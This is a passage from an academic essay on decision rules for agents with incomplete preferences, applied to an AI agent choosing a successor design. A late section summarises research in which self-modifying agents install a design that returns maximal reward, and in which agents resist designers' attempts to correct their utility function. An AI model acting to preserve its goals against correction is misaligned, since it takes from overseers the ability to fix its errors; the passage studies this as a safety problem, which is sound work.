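| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

No gamble is at least as good as another on both heads and tails, so dominance removes nothing. The rules then select as follows:

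- **Interval dominance** permits 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. It forbids gamble 4, whose expected utility never exceeds 2.30, because gamble 5 guarantees 2.35.
- **Maximality** permits 1, 2, 3 and 5. It also forbids gamble 6, because gamble 1 has a higher expected utility at every probability in the range, though at 0.70 the margin is only 0.02.
- **E-admissibility** permits 1, 2 and 3. Gamble 2 is best if the probability of heads is at most 2/5, gamble 3 is best from there to 2/3, and gamble 1 is best above that. Gamble 5 is never best, since even at 2/5 its rivals reach 2.40.
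- **Maximin** permits only 5.
- **Maximax** permits only 2.

Troffaes also diagrams which rules imply which, assuming dominated options have already been removed. Any option that maximax permits is E-admissible, any E-admissible option is maximal, and any maximal option survives interval dominance. An option that maximin permits is also maximal but need not be E-admissible, as gamble 5 illustrates.

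An option with the highest possible expected utility reaches it at some probability, where no rival can do better, so it is E-admissible. An E-admissible option comes first on at least one function, so no rival beats it on all of them, and it is therefore maximal. If one option's lowest score is above another's highest, it beats the other on every function, so interval dominance rules out only options that maximality also rules out. Maximin's choice is maximal because a rival that beat it on every function would also have a higher lowest score.

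As the set of functions shrinks, E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance permit the same options or fewer. The agent described earlier that accepts trades at two to one has more preferences than the original agent, and both maximality and E-admissibility permit it only B and C. Maximin and maximax usually pick a single option even when the agent knows nothing about the probabilities. Troffaes considers them suitable for someone who wants only the most pessimistic or most optimistic answer. He finds interval dominance too permissive to be the final rule, but for a menu of n options it needs only 2n calculations of a lowest or highest expected utility, while maximality needs n² − n. An agent with a thousand candidate successors could therefore use interval dominance to discard some before applying a stricter rule.

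### Why pairwise comparisons are not enough

When only two options are available, maximality and E-admissibility always agree. Both rules permit D when the only alternative is A, since D achieves more knowledge, and when the only alternative is C, since D achieves more health. But when all three are available, maximality permits D and E-admissibility forbids it. The agent's rankings of pairs are enough to determine what maximality permits from any menu, but not what E-admissibility permits.

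In an example from Levi, an agent can take one of two bets on a hypothesis or decline both. The first bet wins $55 if the hypothesis is true and loses $45 if it is false, and the second has these payoffs reversed. The agent values money linearly and rules out no probability for the hypothesis. Whatever the probability, the expected values of the two bets add up to $10, so at least one is worth $5 or more and declining is never best. If each bet instead wins $45 or loses $55, the expected values add up to −$10, and declining is best when the probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, because both bets then have negative expected value.

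The agent ranks no pair of options in either version, so maximality permits all three options in both. E-admissibility permits declining only in the revised version. Levi regards it as a serious defect that maximality gives the same verdict in both versions, because the rule ignores how much the agent stands to win or lose.

The same contrast appears in the five designs. Suppose the agent's utility for each good is the square root of the number of units, so each additional unit adds less utility. Each function still ranks the designs in the same order as before, so maximality still permits A, B, C and D. But with a weight of 0.83 on health, D now scores 2.66, A scores 2.62 and C scores 2.61, so E-admissibility permits D as well. Maximality depends only on each function's ranking of the designs, whereas E-admissibility also depends on the sizes of the differences in utility.

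Levi argues for E-admissibility by analogy with belief. Just as nobody should judge a proposition true after ruling it out as impossible, nobody should choose an option that is not best on any evaluation still under consideration. The analogy is persuasive if the agent has one correct exchange rate but doesn't know what it is. Choosing D is then certainly a mistake, because some other design is better at the correct rate, whatever that is. Levi calls this case imprecision and distinguishes it from indeterminacy, where the agent's judgement itself does not single out one function as correct.

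He applies his rule to indeterminacy too, but there the argument is weaker. If no exchange rate is correct, the agent cannot infer that some other design is better than D. It knows that D is best at no rate, but also that it prefers no available design to D. Supporters of E-admissibility require an option to be best on some utility function, while supporters of maximality require only that the agent prefer no rival to it. The gaps in a successor-choosing agent's preferences could arise because it doesn't know the correct rate or because there isn't one, and the case against D depends partly on which.

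Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion between maximality and E-admissibility. It permits a maximal option only if the functions that rank it at least as high as its different rivals are within a maximum distance of each other, which the agent sets. For D, the closest suitable weights on health are 1/2 against A and 5/7 against C, which differ by 3/14. D is therefore permitted if the agent's maximum is at least 3/14 and forbidden otherwise. With a maximum of zero, the criterion is the same as E-admissibility.

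Economists describe the failure of pairwise reduction as a violation of Sen's property γ, which requires that an option permitted from each of several menus also be permitted when the menus are merged. Maximality satisfies γ, but E-admissibility violates it. Both rules satisfy Sen's property α, which requires that an option permitted from a menu remain permitted when other options are removed. Levi doesn't consider E-admissibility's violation of γ a fault. If D is permitted in a choice between C and D, this only means that some function favours D there, and the agent is not committed to that function in other choices.

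He also allows an agent to use maximin as a secondary rule to choose among the E-admissible options. For the original designs, with every weighting included, this would select C from A, B and C. The combination violates α as well as γ. In the betting example with $55 winnings, declining is not E-admissible when both bets are available. The bets tie on maximin, so the agent may take either. If only one bet is available, maximin requires the agent to decline it.

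Walley likewise treats maximin as an optional secondary rule, but applies it to the maximal options. He worries, among other things, that an agent could refuse each of the $55 bets in turn and end up with nothing, although accepting both would have earned it $10 for certain. Levi replies that an agent that expects both offers should evaluate them together, and that one that doesn't expect the second has no reason to worry about refusing the first.

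### Do compromise weightings belong in the set?

E-admissibility permits C if the set contains every weighting of health and knowledge, but forbids C if the set contains only the health and knowledge functions themselves. Both sets represent the same preferences, so the agent's preferences cannot settle which set to use. E-admissibility therefore requires a decision about which functions belong in the set, and maximality does not.

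Levi requires the set to be convex, so it includes every compromise between any two of its members. This fits his general view that an agent should treat as permissible every probability distribution it has not ruled out. An agent torn between two exchange rates has usually not ruled out the rates in between. But the extreme agent in the example refuses to trade health for knowledge at any rate. This could mean either that it has adopted no exchange rate or that it has rejected them all. On the second reading, the compromise functions don't belong in its set.

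In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane reject the requirement of convexity. Their rule permits an option if it is best according to at least one pair of a probability distribution and a utility function in the set. The rule coincides with Levi's E-admissibility when the set contains every pairing of a probability distribution from one convex set with a utility function from another.

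Their main example is about medical treatment. One treatment succeeds only if the patient is not allergic, and another succeeds only if the patient is. Success has a utility of 1 and failure 0. A third plan is to give the first treatment if the weather is cloudy and the second if it is sunny, which lowers the utility by 0.01. One expert gives the allergy a probability of 0.4 and sunshine a probability of 0.2, while another gives them 0.6 and 0.8. Both experts consider the allergy and the weather independent.

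| Plan | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for non-allergic patients | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Treatment for allergic patients | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Treatment chosen by the weather | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Neither expert would base the treatment on the weather, since each thinks one of the ordinary treatments is better. But doing so is the best plan under the average of their distributions, because averaging makes the allergy and the weather correlated. The patient then has a 56% chance of being allergic if it is sunny and a 50% chance overall. A convex set would therefore permit a plan that pays for information both experts consider irrelevant.

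The objection applies only to a doctor who has to settle on a complete plan in advance. Suppose she could either treat the patient now or pay to learn the weather first. Seidenfeld and colleagues say that their rules for sequential choices would forbid paying, whether or not the set is convex, and they believe Levi accepts these rules too. Dropping convexity would also not help an agent that uses maximality. Neither ordinary treatment beats the weather plan according to both experts, so maximality permits the plan even when the set contains only the two experts' distributions.

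The numbers resemble those for A, B and C, where C is mediocre on each function but has the highest average. But the weather plan is absurd because of the false correlation, and a compromise between health and knowledge doesn't create one. When the outcomes are known and only the utilities vary, every preference that two functions share also holds in their average. I see no comparable objection to including the compromises in that case. Excluding them is awkward, because an agent that cares about both goods could then choose either of the two most lopsided designs but not the one that achieves a good deal of both.

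The dispute is harder when both beliefs and values are unsettled. Levi's approach combines every permissible probability distribution with every permissible utility function. In the earlier two-state example, both probability-utility pairs favoured X over Y. But combining the first pair's probability of 0.1 with the second pair's utility of 0.4 gives X an expected utility of 0.07 and Y 0.18, so the shared preference disappears. Levi acknowledges that this kind of objection is serious. His 1999 reply, *Value Commitments, Value Conflict, and the Separability of Belief and Value*, traces the disagreement to how far belief and value can be separated. An agent that is unsure both what its successors would do and how to value the results has to decide this before it can apply E-admissibility.

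Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that for any two different sets of probability distributions, there is a finite menu from which E-admissibility permits different options. Maximality, by contrast, permits the same options when all weighted averages of a set's distributions are added to the set, because any preference shared by the original distributions is also shared by their averages.

### Axioms for the two main rules

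Seidenfeld and colleagues also give axioms that any rule of their kind must satisfy. Adding options to a menu never makes a forbidden option permitted, and neither does deleting other forbidden options. Mixing every option with the same further option, in the same proportion, leaves the verdicts unchanged. This is a form of independence, and maximin violates it. An option that is forbidden when lotteries over the menu are available is also forbidden without them, an axiom that maximality violates. The remaining axioms concern continuity and dominance.

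A more recent pair of theorems identifies each of the two main rules exactly. They cover choices from finite menus of gambles, with a single utility scale, and assume that the rule is "Archimedean". Roughly, this means three things:

- Adding the same gamble to every option leaves the verdicts unchanged.
- A gamble that is sure to gain at least some fixed positive amount is an improvement, and improvements remain improvements when the agent scales them up or down or adds them together.
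- If one option is better than another, the agent would still want to swap after paying some small enough price.

Two further properties separate maximality from E-admissibility. A rule is binary if it permits an option from a menu exactly when it permits that option in a pairwise choice against each of the others. A rule is mixing if adding lotteries over the menu never rules out an option that was permitted without them. Maximality violates this second condition. An Archimedean rule is binary if and only if it is maximality for some set of probability distributions, and it is mixing if and only if it is E-admissibility for some such set. Neither set has to be convex, so these axioms do not settle the dispute between Levi and his critics.

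A rule that is Archimedean, binary and mixing maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution. The theorems also apply to the designs if health and knowledge replace heads and tails, and weights replace probabilities. An agent that recognises more than one weighting therefore cannot have an Archimedean rule that is both binary and mixing. If its rule is binary, it may choose D, since D is permitted against each of the other designs. If its rule is mixing, whether it may choose D depends on what lotteries over the other designs can achieve.

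## Whether a lottery can rule out an option that no single option beats

Suppose the agent chooses at random, installing A with probability 0.7 and C with probability 0.3. It then expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 units of health and 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 units of knowledge, while D yields 9 and 1. No single design beats D, but this lottery has a higher expected score on both functions. So does any other lottery over A and C that gives A a probability between 2/3 and 5/6.

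The main argument for forbidding D has four premises:

1. The agent prefers one option to another if the first has a higher expected score on every function in the set.
2. The lottery has a higher expected score than D on every function in the set.
3. The lottery is available.
4. An agent may not choose an option if it prefers another available option.

Supporters of maximality can't reject the last premise, because it is their own rule. The arithmetic also holds, as long as each extra unit of health or knowledge counts as much as the one before. With the square-root utilities considered earlier, the lottery does not beat D, because it scores 3.007 on health against D's 3 but only 0.73 on knowledge against D's 1. The remaining points to dispute are whether the agent can choose the lottery and whether it must prefer the lottery to D.

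### When the two rules agree

If the argument works, it also applies to options other than D. Schervish and colleagues restate a theorem of Walley's. If a menu contains every lottery over its members, and the set of probability distributions is convex and closed (meaning that it includes its own boundary), then maximality and E-admissibility permit exactly the same options. The theorem applies equally to weights on health and knowledge. Schervish and colleagues add that every forbidden option is beaten by some lottery over only E-admissible options, as D is beaten by a lottery over A and C.

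We can see why by plotting each design as a point, with health on the horizontal axis and knowledge on the vertical. The lotteries fill the smallest convex polygon containing the designs. The points better than a given option in this polygon lie above and to the right of it, so if no lottery beats the option, none of those points is in the polygon. A straight line can always be drawn between two convex regions that don't overlap (in more dimensions, a separating hyperplane). Since the region of better points extends indefinitely upwards and to the right, the line cannot slope upwards, so it corresponds to a pair of non-negative weights. With those weights, nothing in the polygon scores higher than the option, so the option is E-admissible.

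D fails this test because the edge from A to C passes through (9, 2), directly above D. Without lotteries there are only five separate points, and D can be undominated without ever coming first. With lotteries, both rules permit A, B, C, any lottery over A and C, and any lottery over B and C. Both forbid an even lottery over A and B, because its expected values of (5, 5) are lower than C's.

Schervish and colleagues show that the rules also agree when the set contains none of its boundary, as long as the menu consists of finitely many options and the lotteries over them. So for the five designs, it makes no difference whether the set includes the functions that value only health or only knowledge. With infinitely many options, the rules can disagree, as they do about the design at (10, 0) on the quarter circle described earlier.

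It can also fail for a finite menu if the set contains only part of its boundary. Their counterexample has three states. The set contains every distribution in which state 1 has a probability of at most 1/3 and state 2 is at most twice as likely as state 1, except those in which state 1 has a probability of 0.2 or less and state 2 is exactly twice as likely. The act f₁ pays 0.2 in every state, f₂ pays 1 in state 1 and nothing otherwise, and g pays −1.8, 1.2 and 0.2 in the three states. Their expected utilities under three distributions are as follows.

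| Probabilities of the states | In the set? | f₁ | f₂ | Even lottery over f₁ and f₂ | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.19, 0.71 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.20, 0.40, 0.40 | No | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.30, 0.60, 0.10 | Yes | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The act g ties for first place only under distributions that the set leaves out, such as the one in the middle row, so E-admissibility forbids it. But no lottery over f₁ and f₂ beats g under every distribution in the set. In the bottom row, f₁ by itself merely ties with g. Any lottery that gives f₂ some chance does worse than g under some distribution in the set close to the excluded ones, as the even lottery does in the top row. Maximality therefore permits g.

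This result depends on a strict standard, under which one option beats another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution. Here f₁ is at least as good as g under every distribution and better under some. An agent whose preferences follow the formula of Dubra and colleagues already prefers f₁ to g, so for that agent maximality also rules out g.

### Whether the agent can choose the lottery

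An agent that can install either A or C can use random numbers to pick between them with any probabilities, but it then has to act on the result. Suppose the draw selects C. The agent still doesn't prefer C to D, so its preferences allow it to ignore the draw and install D. The lottery is a real option only if the agent can bind itself, for instance through a contract that lets the draw decide, or can rely on itself to follow through.

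Sometimes lotteries are unavailable, as when an overseer has to approve one named design. An available option usually isn't ruled out just because the agent prefers an unavailable one. If C were removed from the menu, maximality would no longer rule out E. Yet some theorists hold that lotteries count even when nobody can choose them. Evren describes three lotteries, none of which the agent prefers to another, where a 50–50 mixture of two is better than the third. His refined standard of rational choice excludes the third, even if the mixture is not on the menu.

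Ruling out D can be defended even if the lottery is not available. Under any weighting, the lottery's score is an average of the scores of A and C, so if the lottery beats D, at least one of A and C does too. On this reading, the lottery is only a quick way to prove that D never comes first, which the table of weights already showed.

The proof is sound, but it makes the lottery argument depend on Levi's claim that an agent may choose only what is best according to at least one of its utility functions. An agent that recognises no correct exchange rate can still reply that it prefers no available design to D. So if lotteries are unavailable, the argument gives supporters of maximality no new reason to forbid D.

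### Whether the agent must prefer the lottery

If the draw selects A, the agent gets one more unit of health and one less of knowledge than D would have achieved. If it selects C, the agent gets two fewer units of health and five more of knowledge. The agent prefers neither result to D, so it is unclear why it should prefer a chance of getting one or the other.

The principle behind this question led Lederman to doubt Independence. Under this principle, which he calls Negative Dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. This is hardly controversial when preferences are complete, because it then rules out only preferring a lottery whose best outcome is no better than the worst outcome of the alternative.

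In Lederman (2023), *Of marbles and matchsticks*, a collector called Mira values both marbles and matchsticks. She would not rank gaining four of one and losing two of the other against keeping what she has. She is offered a coin toss in which she gains four matchsticks and loses two marbles on heads, and the reverse on tails. On average she gains one of each, but she prefers neither outcome to what she has now.

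Lederman first thought that Mira was free to decline. He came to see the case as a puzzle because two modest assumptions imply that she must prefer the game. One is Independence, the axiom about mixing lotteries. The other is that gambles on a single good are worth their average to someone who values that good linearly and is neutral about risk. The derivation has four steps, with prizes written as (matchsticks, marbles):

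1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is as good to Mira as no change, and so is the same gamble on marbles.
2. By Independence, a four-sided die that yields (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4) is also as good as no change.
3. Improve two of the prizes, turning (−4, 0) into (−4, 4) and (0, −4) into (4, −4). Mira prefers the improved die to no change.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is worth (−2, 4), and an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is worth (4, −2). By Independence, the improved die is as good as the original game.

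So Mira must prefer the game, which violates Negative Dominance. Several of these claims are plausible, but at least one must go.

**Changing how the agent values one good** does not always remove the conflict. Lederman shows that it persists if Mira cares less about each extra marble or dislikes risk, provided that she still regards each gamble on a single good as equivalent to some definite amount of that good. An agent can avoid the conflict if its set contains every utility function that never falls as health or knowledge rises. One such function gives a score of 1 to any design with at least nine units of health and one of knowledge, and 0 to the rest. It ranks D first among the five designs and gives the lottery over A and C a score of 0, so even E-admissibility would permit D. But this agent could rank very few gambles. For example, it would not prefer a 50% chance of 100 units of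 health, and otherwise none, to one unit for certain.

Lederman develops the option of **giving up Independence**. In his consistent theory, a lottery is worth its expected value if the agent can rank all its outcomes. Mira would therefore value an even chance of gaining four of each object or losing two of each at its average, but she would not value the game that troubles her that way. On this theory, no lottery over A, B and C is better than D, so maximality permits D even when every lottery is available.

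Lederman's theory gives up the multi-utility representation, and he has found no simple utility formula to replace it. The theory also implies, strangely, that the die in step 2 is no longer as good as no change, although it combines two gambles that are each as good as no change. Theories of risk aversion explain violations of Independence by how bad the worst result might be, and he doesn't see how that explanation could apply here.

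Giving up Negative Dominance leaves the sets of utility functions intact, but Lederman thinks it has its own drawback. Mira is supposed to care about games only for their prizes, yet she must prefer one game to another without preferring any of its prizes to any of the other's. He also thinks it seems odd for D to be permitted in a choice among A, C and D, where A and C are permitted too, but forbidden when the only alternative is a draw between A and C. Levi's rule avoids this by forbidding D in the three-way choice as well, but it still permits D against A alone and against C alone, which Lederman finds implausible in a similar case.

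Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, deny that the preference needs special explanation. They describe a choice between a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a gamble with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values salary and holiday linearly would presumably prefer the certain job, even if she could not rank it against either package in the gamble. Negative Dominance would prohibit this preference, and would also prohibit the agent from preferring C, at (7, 6), to an even chance of A or B, which averages (5, 5).

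On their account, the reasons for choosing a gamble come from the reasons for choosing its outcomes, and those reasons can add up even when no outcome is better overall than the alternative. Compared with D, the lottery has a 0.7 chance of one more unit of health and a 0.3 chance of two fewer, for an average gain of 0.1. Its average gain in knowledge is 0.8. The agent cares only about health and knowledge, so it has reason to prefer the lottery.

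This is a good reply if health and knowledge are what the agent cares about. It is weaker if the functions are only a record of which pairs the agent ranks, since there may then be no separate considerations to add up. Lederman suggests another defence, for people who think that one option is always better but that it can be indeterminate which. The game could then be determinately better for Mira even though neither prize is. He admits that this won't help anyone who thinks that "better than" itself has gaps.

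### The sweetened box

In Hare (2010), *Take the sugar*, a coin decides which of two incomparable prizes goes into which of two opaque boxes. You know that the right-hand box also contains a dollar, but not which prize is in it. The question is whether you are required to take the right-hand box.

Suppose the prizes are designs A and B, and the sweetener adds one unit of health and one unit of knowledge.

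| Box | Heads | Tails | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | (5, 5) |
| Sweetened | B+ (1, 11) | A+ (11, 1) | (6, 6) |

Every weighting gives the sweetened box 6 and the plain box 5. Any function that ranks A+ above A and B+ above B also favours the sweetened box, even if it doesn't value the goods linearly. Yet whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the two boxes' contents.

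Hare found strong arguments on both sides but leaned towards a theory he called prospectism, which requires taking the sweetened box. Prospectism permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on some coherent completion of the agent's preferences, so it is E-admissibility with the completions as the set of utility functions. Bales and colleagues reject it in favour of a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an option if, in every state, its outcome is no worse than that of any alternative. The plain box meets this condition.

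Negative Dominance doesn't settle the dispute, because the agent prefers A+ to A, even though the two come with different coin results. Lederman's theory without Independence also requires choosing the sweetened box. One can therefore reject the lottery argument against D and still choose that box.

Hare's simplest argument for the sweetened box is that the dollar is a reason to take it and there is no reason to take the other. Bales and colleagues reply that such reasons can't be separated from the outcomes they belong to. In their example, your house has burnt down and a charity offers you a choice of two boxes, each with a clothing voucher inside. If a coin lands heads, the right box has a voucher for a suit shop and the left has one for a casual clothes shop, and on tails they are swapped. The charity then adds a dollar to the right box and, on heads, a suit to both. Counting each item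 separately would favour the right box, because the chances of getting each item are the same except for the dollar. But you would far rather have the casual voucher and a suit than any other outcome, and only the left box offers that. This is an effective reply to Hare's simple argument, but not to the use of utility functions, which score whole outcomes.

Another argument compares this case with one in which a coin has chosen the prize in a single box, and you can take the box with or without a dollar. You should obviously take the dollar, and your chances of each result are the same as with two boxes. Bales and colleagues answer that with one box, the dollar improves the result in each state, whatever the odds. With two boxes, Hare's argument works only if the odds are close to even. In the numerical version, the sweetened box has higher expected values on both functions only if its chance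 of containing A+ is between 45% and 55%. If a die sets that chance at 1/6, the sweetened box has expected values of about (2.7, 9.3), against (8.3, 1.7) for the plain box, and the agent ranks neither above the other.

Defenders of the plain box also argue that you would have no preference if you could look inside, and that you should defer to your better-informed self. Francis and Gustafsson answer that such deference fails in other cases. Suppose that one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you the reverse. You know that you would not be indifferent between them if you knew how the coin landed, but you should be indifferent now.

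The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, discussed by Lederman and also by Francis and Gustafsson, objects that requiring the agent to take the sweetened box goes beyond what people care about, which is achieving value. The agent can be certain that the sweetened box will not bring it anything better than the plain box would have. Francis and Gustafsson test the idea that states in which the agent has no preference between the outcomes should count as neutral. If they do, the agent should prefer a gamble that is better in one state and never worse. Suppose there are three equally likely states and three gambles, which pay (A+, B, A), (A, A+, B) and (B, A, A+). Each gamble is better than the next in one state and unranked against it in the other two, and the last compares with the first in the same way, so the agent's preferences would form a cycle. Bales and colleagues find plausible a stronger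 version of Competitiveness that would require these same choices between pairs, although their case against Hare uses only the weaker version.

Francis and Gustafsson also argue directly for the sweetened box. Let N be a design that achieves nothing, so that both A and B are better than it. They assume it makes no difference to the agent whether heads brings A and tails brings N or the reverse, and likewise for B and N. Their argument uses four gambles on three equally likely states.

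| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | N |
| 2 | N | B | A |
| 3 | B | N | A |
| 4 | B | A | N |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only by swapping N with A or B. If the agent ignores states in which two gambles have the same result, it is indifferent between each gamble and the next, and by transitivity between gambles 1 and 4. These differ only by swapping A and B, so it shouldn't matter which side of the coin brings which prize. The agent can therefore swap the plain box's two prizes before comparing the boxes, and the sweetened box is then better on both heads and tails. An opponent could reject the assumption about N, but Francis and Gustafsson think this would mean abandoning almost all reasoning from probabilities.

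Lederman has a further objection to the permission to take the plain box. Suppose that in one gamble Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, while in another she loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The averages are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so if she values gambles on a single good at their average, she prefers the gamble on marbles. But she plausibly ranks neither result above the other on heads or on tails, so Competitiveness permits the gamble on matchsticks. Supporters of Competitiveness must therefore reject an ordinary way of valuing gambles on one good, as well as Independence. That is a serious drawback, and together with the argument from swapping, it makes the case for the sweetened box stronger than the case for the lottery over D.

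### Successors with uncertain results

A successor whose results are uncertain is already a lottery, even if the agent has no way to randomize its choice. If a sixth design has a 0.7 chance of performing like A and a 0.3 chance of performing like C, the agent can choose that lottery by choosing the design. The theories disagree about whether this design rules out D.

| Theory | Uncertain design or D | Sweetened or plain box |
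|---|---|---|
| Set of utility functions (health and knowledge) | Must take the uncertain design | Must take the sweetened box |
| Lederman's theory without Independence | May take either | Must take the sweetened box |
| Competitiveness | May take either | May take either |

An agent using a set of utility functions needs to know only the odds of each result for each successor, but to apply Competitiveness it must also know which results of different successors would occur together.

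Suppose that two successors each have an even chance of turning out like A or like B, and one of them has the sweetener. If both turn out the same way, the sweetened successor is better in every state. A set of utility functions and Lederman's theory both require choosing it. Competitiveness by itself only permits choosing it, but Bales and colleagues also accept ordinary dominance reasoning, which requires it. If each turns out like A exactly when the other turns out like B, the choice is the same as Hare's, and Competitiveness permits choosing the plain successor. If their results are independent, they turn out alike half the time, and the plain successor is worse in those states, so Competitiveness no longer guarantees that choosing it is permissible.

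## How an agent with several utility functions evaluates a successor

The table of five designs gave the health and knowledge each successor would achieve. In practice, the agent would have to work out these numbers from the designs. It would predict what each successor would do and what would result, then score that result with each of its own utility functions to get the successor's value vector.

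The agent uses a successor's goals only to predict what the successor will do. If a successor values statues, the agent can expect it to build them, but the statues add nothing to the successor's value vector unless one of the agent's own utility functions assigns them value. Two successors with different goals have the same value vector if they would bring about the same results. Knowing that a successor would perfectly maximise some utility function does not help either because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, every policy maximises the function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one the policy recommends.

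### Three ways to evaluate a self-modification

Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that can modify themselves. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in which policy they expect to choose their later actions.

Suppose an agent has one utility function, health + knowledge, and now runs design C, which scores 13. It could instead install design G, whose utility function returns the maximum score whatever happens. G would have no reason to do anything in particular and would achieve only 2 units each of health and knowledge, for a score of 4 under the agent's current utility function.

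| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to follow | Evaluation of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The successor's function | The present policy | The highest possible score |
| Ignorant | The present function | The present policy | 13, the same as C |
| Realistic | The present function | The successor's policy | 4, worse than C |

The hedonistic agent installs G. In the paper's model, each step brings a utility between 0 and 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, where γ is less than 1. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9. The hedonistic agent expects G to reach this maximum.

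The ignorant agent has no preference between C and G, so it might install G by accident. Designers who assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world typically build this kind of agent.

The realistic agent keeps C. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts chooses actions that are optimal by the original utility function. Suppose some successor would act suboptimally after a certain observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so it expects strictly less utility from that successor than from its original policy and does not install it. The guarantee covers only situations the agent can reach by following its policy.

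It also requires perfect optimisation. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies agents whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to ε. With a discount factor of γ, a loss of L that arrives t − 1 steps from now counts today as γ^(t − 1) × L, so a choice within the permitted error can lead to a later loss of ε/γ^(t − 1). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the worst-case loss reaches its maximum of 10 within about 67 steps.

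A perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function is safer. Its worst-case loss is about 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2 with the same numbers. This loss does not grow with time, because the agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong function. Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that an actual agent may lose less.

### Applying the evaluation function by function

Everitt and colleagues consider only agents with a single utility function. A natural extension is for an agent with a set of functions to predict a successor's behaviour once, then calculate the successor's realistic value separately under each function. G then has the value vector (2, 2) and C has (7, 6), so the agent prefers C.

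Only part of the guarantee holds when the agent has several utility functions. With one function, all the best successors have the same value, so the agent loses nothing by choosing among them arbitrarily. But maximality and E-admissibility both permit an agent with two functions that now runs A to install B, and it loses 10 units of health by doing so. The agent can still avoid any successor that another available successor dominates.

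An earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), reaches a similar conclusion about self-modification but lets an agent modify itself only for a strict increase in value, on the grounds that a change without improvement isn't worth the effort. This requirement only breaks ties when the agent has one utility function, but when it has several, the requirement becomes the status quo rule and forbids the change from A to B.

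Everitt and colleagues also describe a drawback of realistic evaluation. If designers make a mistake in an agent's utility function and later try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the corrected successor scores lower by the present function. An agent with several functions has this reason to resist only if it prefers its present design to the new one. It would prefer to stop its designers from replacing C with E, but has no such preference if they want to replace C with A. (It might resist anyway, since its preferences permit either result.)

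### Which utility functions a successor may have

Suppose the agent wants a successor with complete preferences, represented by a single utility function. Weighted sums of the agent's own utility functions are the obvious candidates. If all the weights are positive, an option that dominates another has a higher weighted sum, so a successor that maximises the sum never chooses a dominated option.

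The converse requires the attainable value vectors to form a convex set. In Critch (2017), *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, the set is convex because a machine can draw a random number before it receives any input and use it to choose which policy to follow from then on. For any undominated vector, the separating line described earlier then gives non-negative weights, not all zero, under which no attainable vector has a higher weighted sum. Without the random draw, the converse can fail, as it does for D.

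Weights of zero cause two problems. First, a successor that maximises health alone may choose F, at (10, −1), because F ties with A on health. Critch's definition of Pareto optimality doesn't exclude F either, since it rules out a policy only if another is strictly better on both functions.

Second, some undominated options, such as the design at (10, 0) on the quarter circle, are optimal only if one weight is zero. Positive weights can still select designs as close to that one as we like. A successor that maximises health + 0.1 × knowledge would choose roughly (9.95, 1.00), and one that maximises health + 0.01 × knowledge would choose roughly (10.00, 0.10). Evren cites a 1953 theorem by Arrow, Barankin and Blackwell, which implies that every undominated option in a compact convex set of value vectors can be approximated in this way. If the menu consists of finitely many options and the lotteries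 over them, every undominated option is exactly optimal for some positive weights.

A successor could also reach (10, 0) by maximising health and using knowledge only to break ties. It too would choose A over F, but its preferences would be lexicographic, so no single expected utility function could represent them.

The extreme agent in the example can accept a successor with any positive weights. An agent with more preferences has fewer suitable successors. For the agent that accepts trades at two to one, every positive weighted sum of its two functions gives health between half and twice the weight of knowledge. A successor that valued health three times as much as knowledge would give up 2.5 units of knowledge for one of health, which this agent considers a loss.

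### Harsanyi's theorem

Could a successor avoid dominated options on every menu without maximising a weighted sum? A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 implies that it could not, if it has a single utility function. The theorem is about a social planner who ranks lotteries on behalf of several individuals. The planner and the individuals all have complete preferences and maximise expected utility. Danan et al., in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem*, give two versions:

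- **Pareto indifference** requires the planner to be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. The planner meets this condition if and only if its utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' functions, plus a constant. Some weights may be negative.
- **Pareto preference** requires the planner to consider one lottery at least as good as another whenever every individual does. This is equivalent to a weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant.

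Coulhon and Mongin (1989) note that Harsanyi was content with the first version and that his original proof was faulty. They and others have since given correct proofs.

We can apply the theorem to successors by treating the agent's utility functions as the individuals and the successor as the planner. Suppose the successor has a utility function v and never chooses a dominated lottery from any menu.

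1. The successor must be indifferent between lotteries p and q that score the same on all the agent's functions. Suppose instead that v ranks p higher. Take some lottery r that dominates another, s, and mix a little r into q and equally little s into p. The mixture containing q now dominates the other, but if the amounts are small enough, v still ranks the mixture containing p higher. The successor would choose the dominated mixture.
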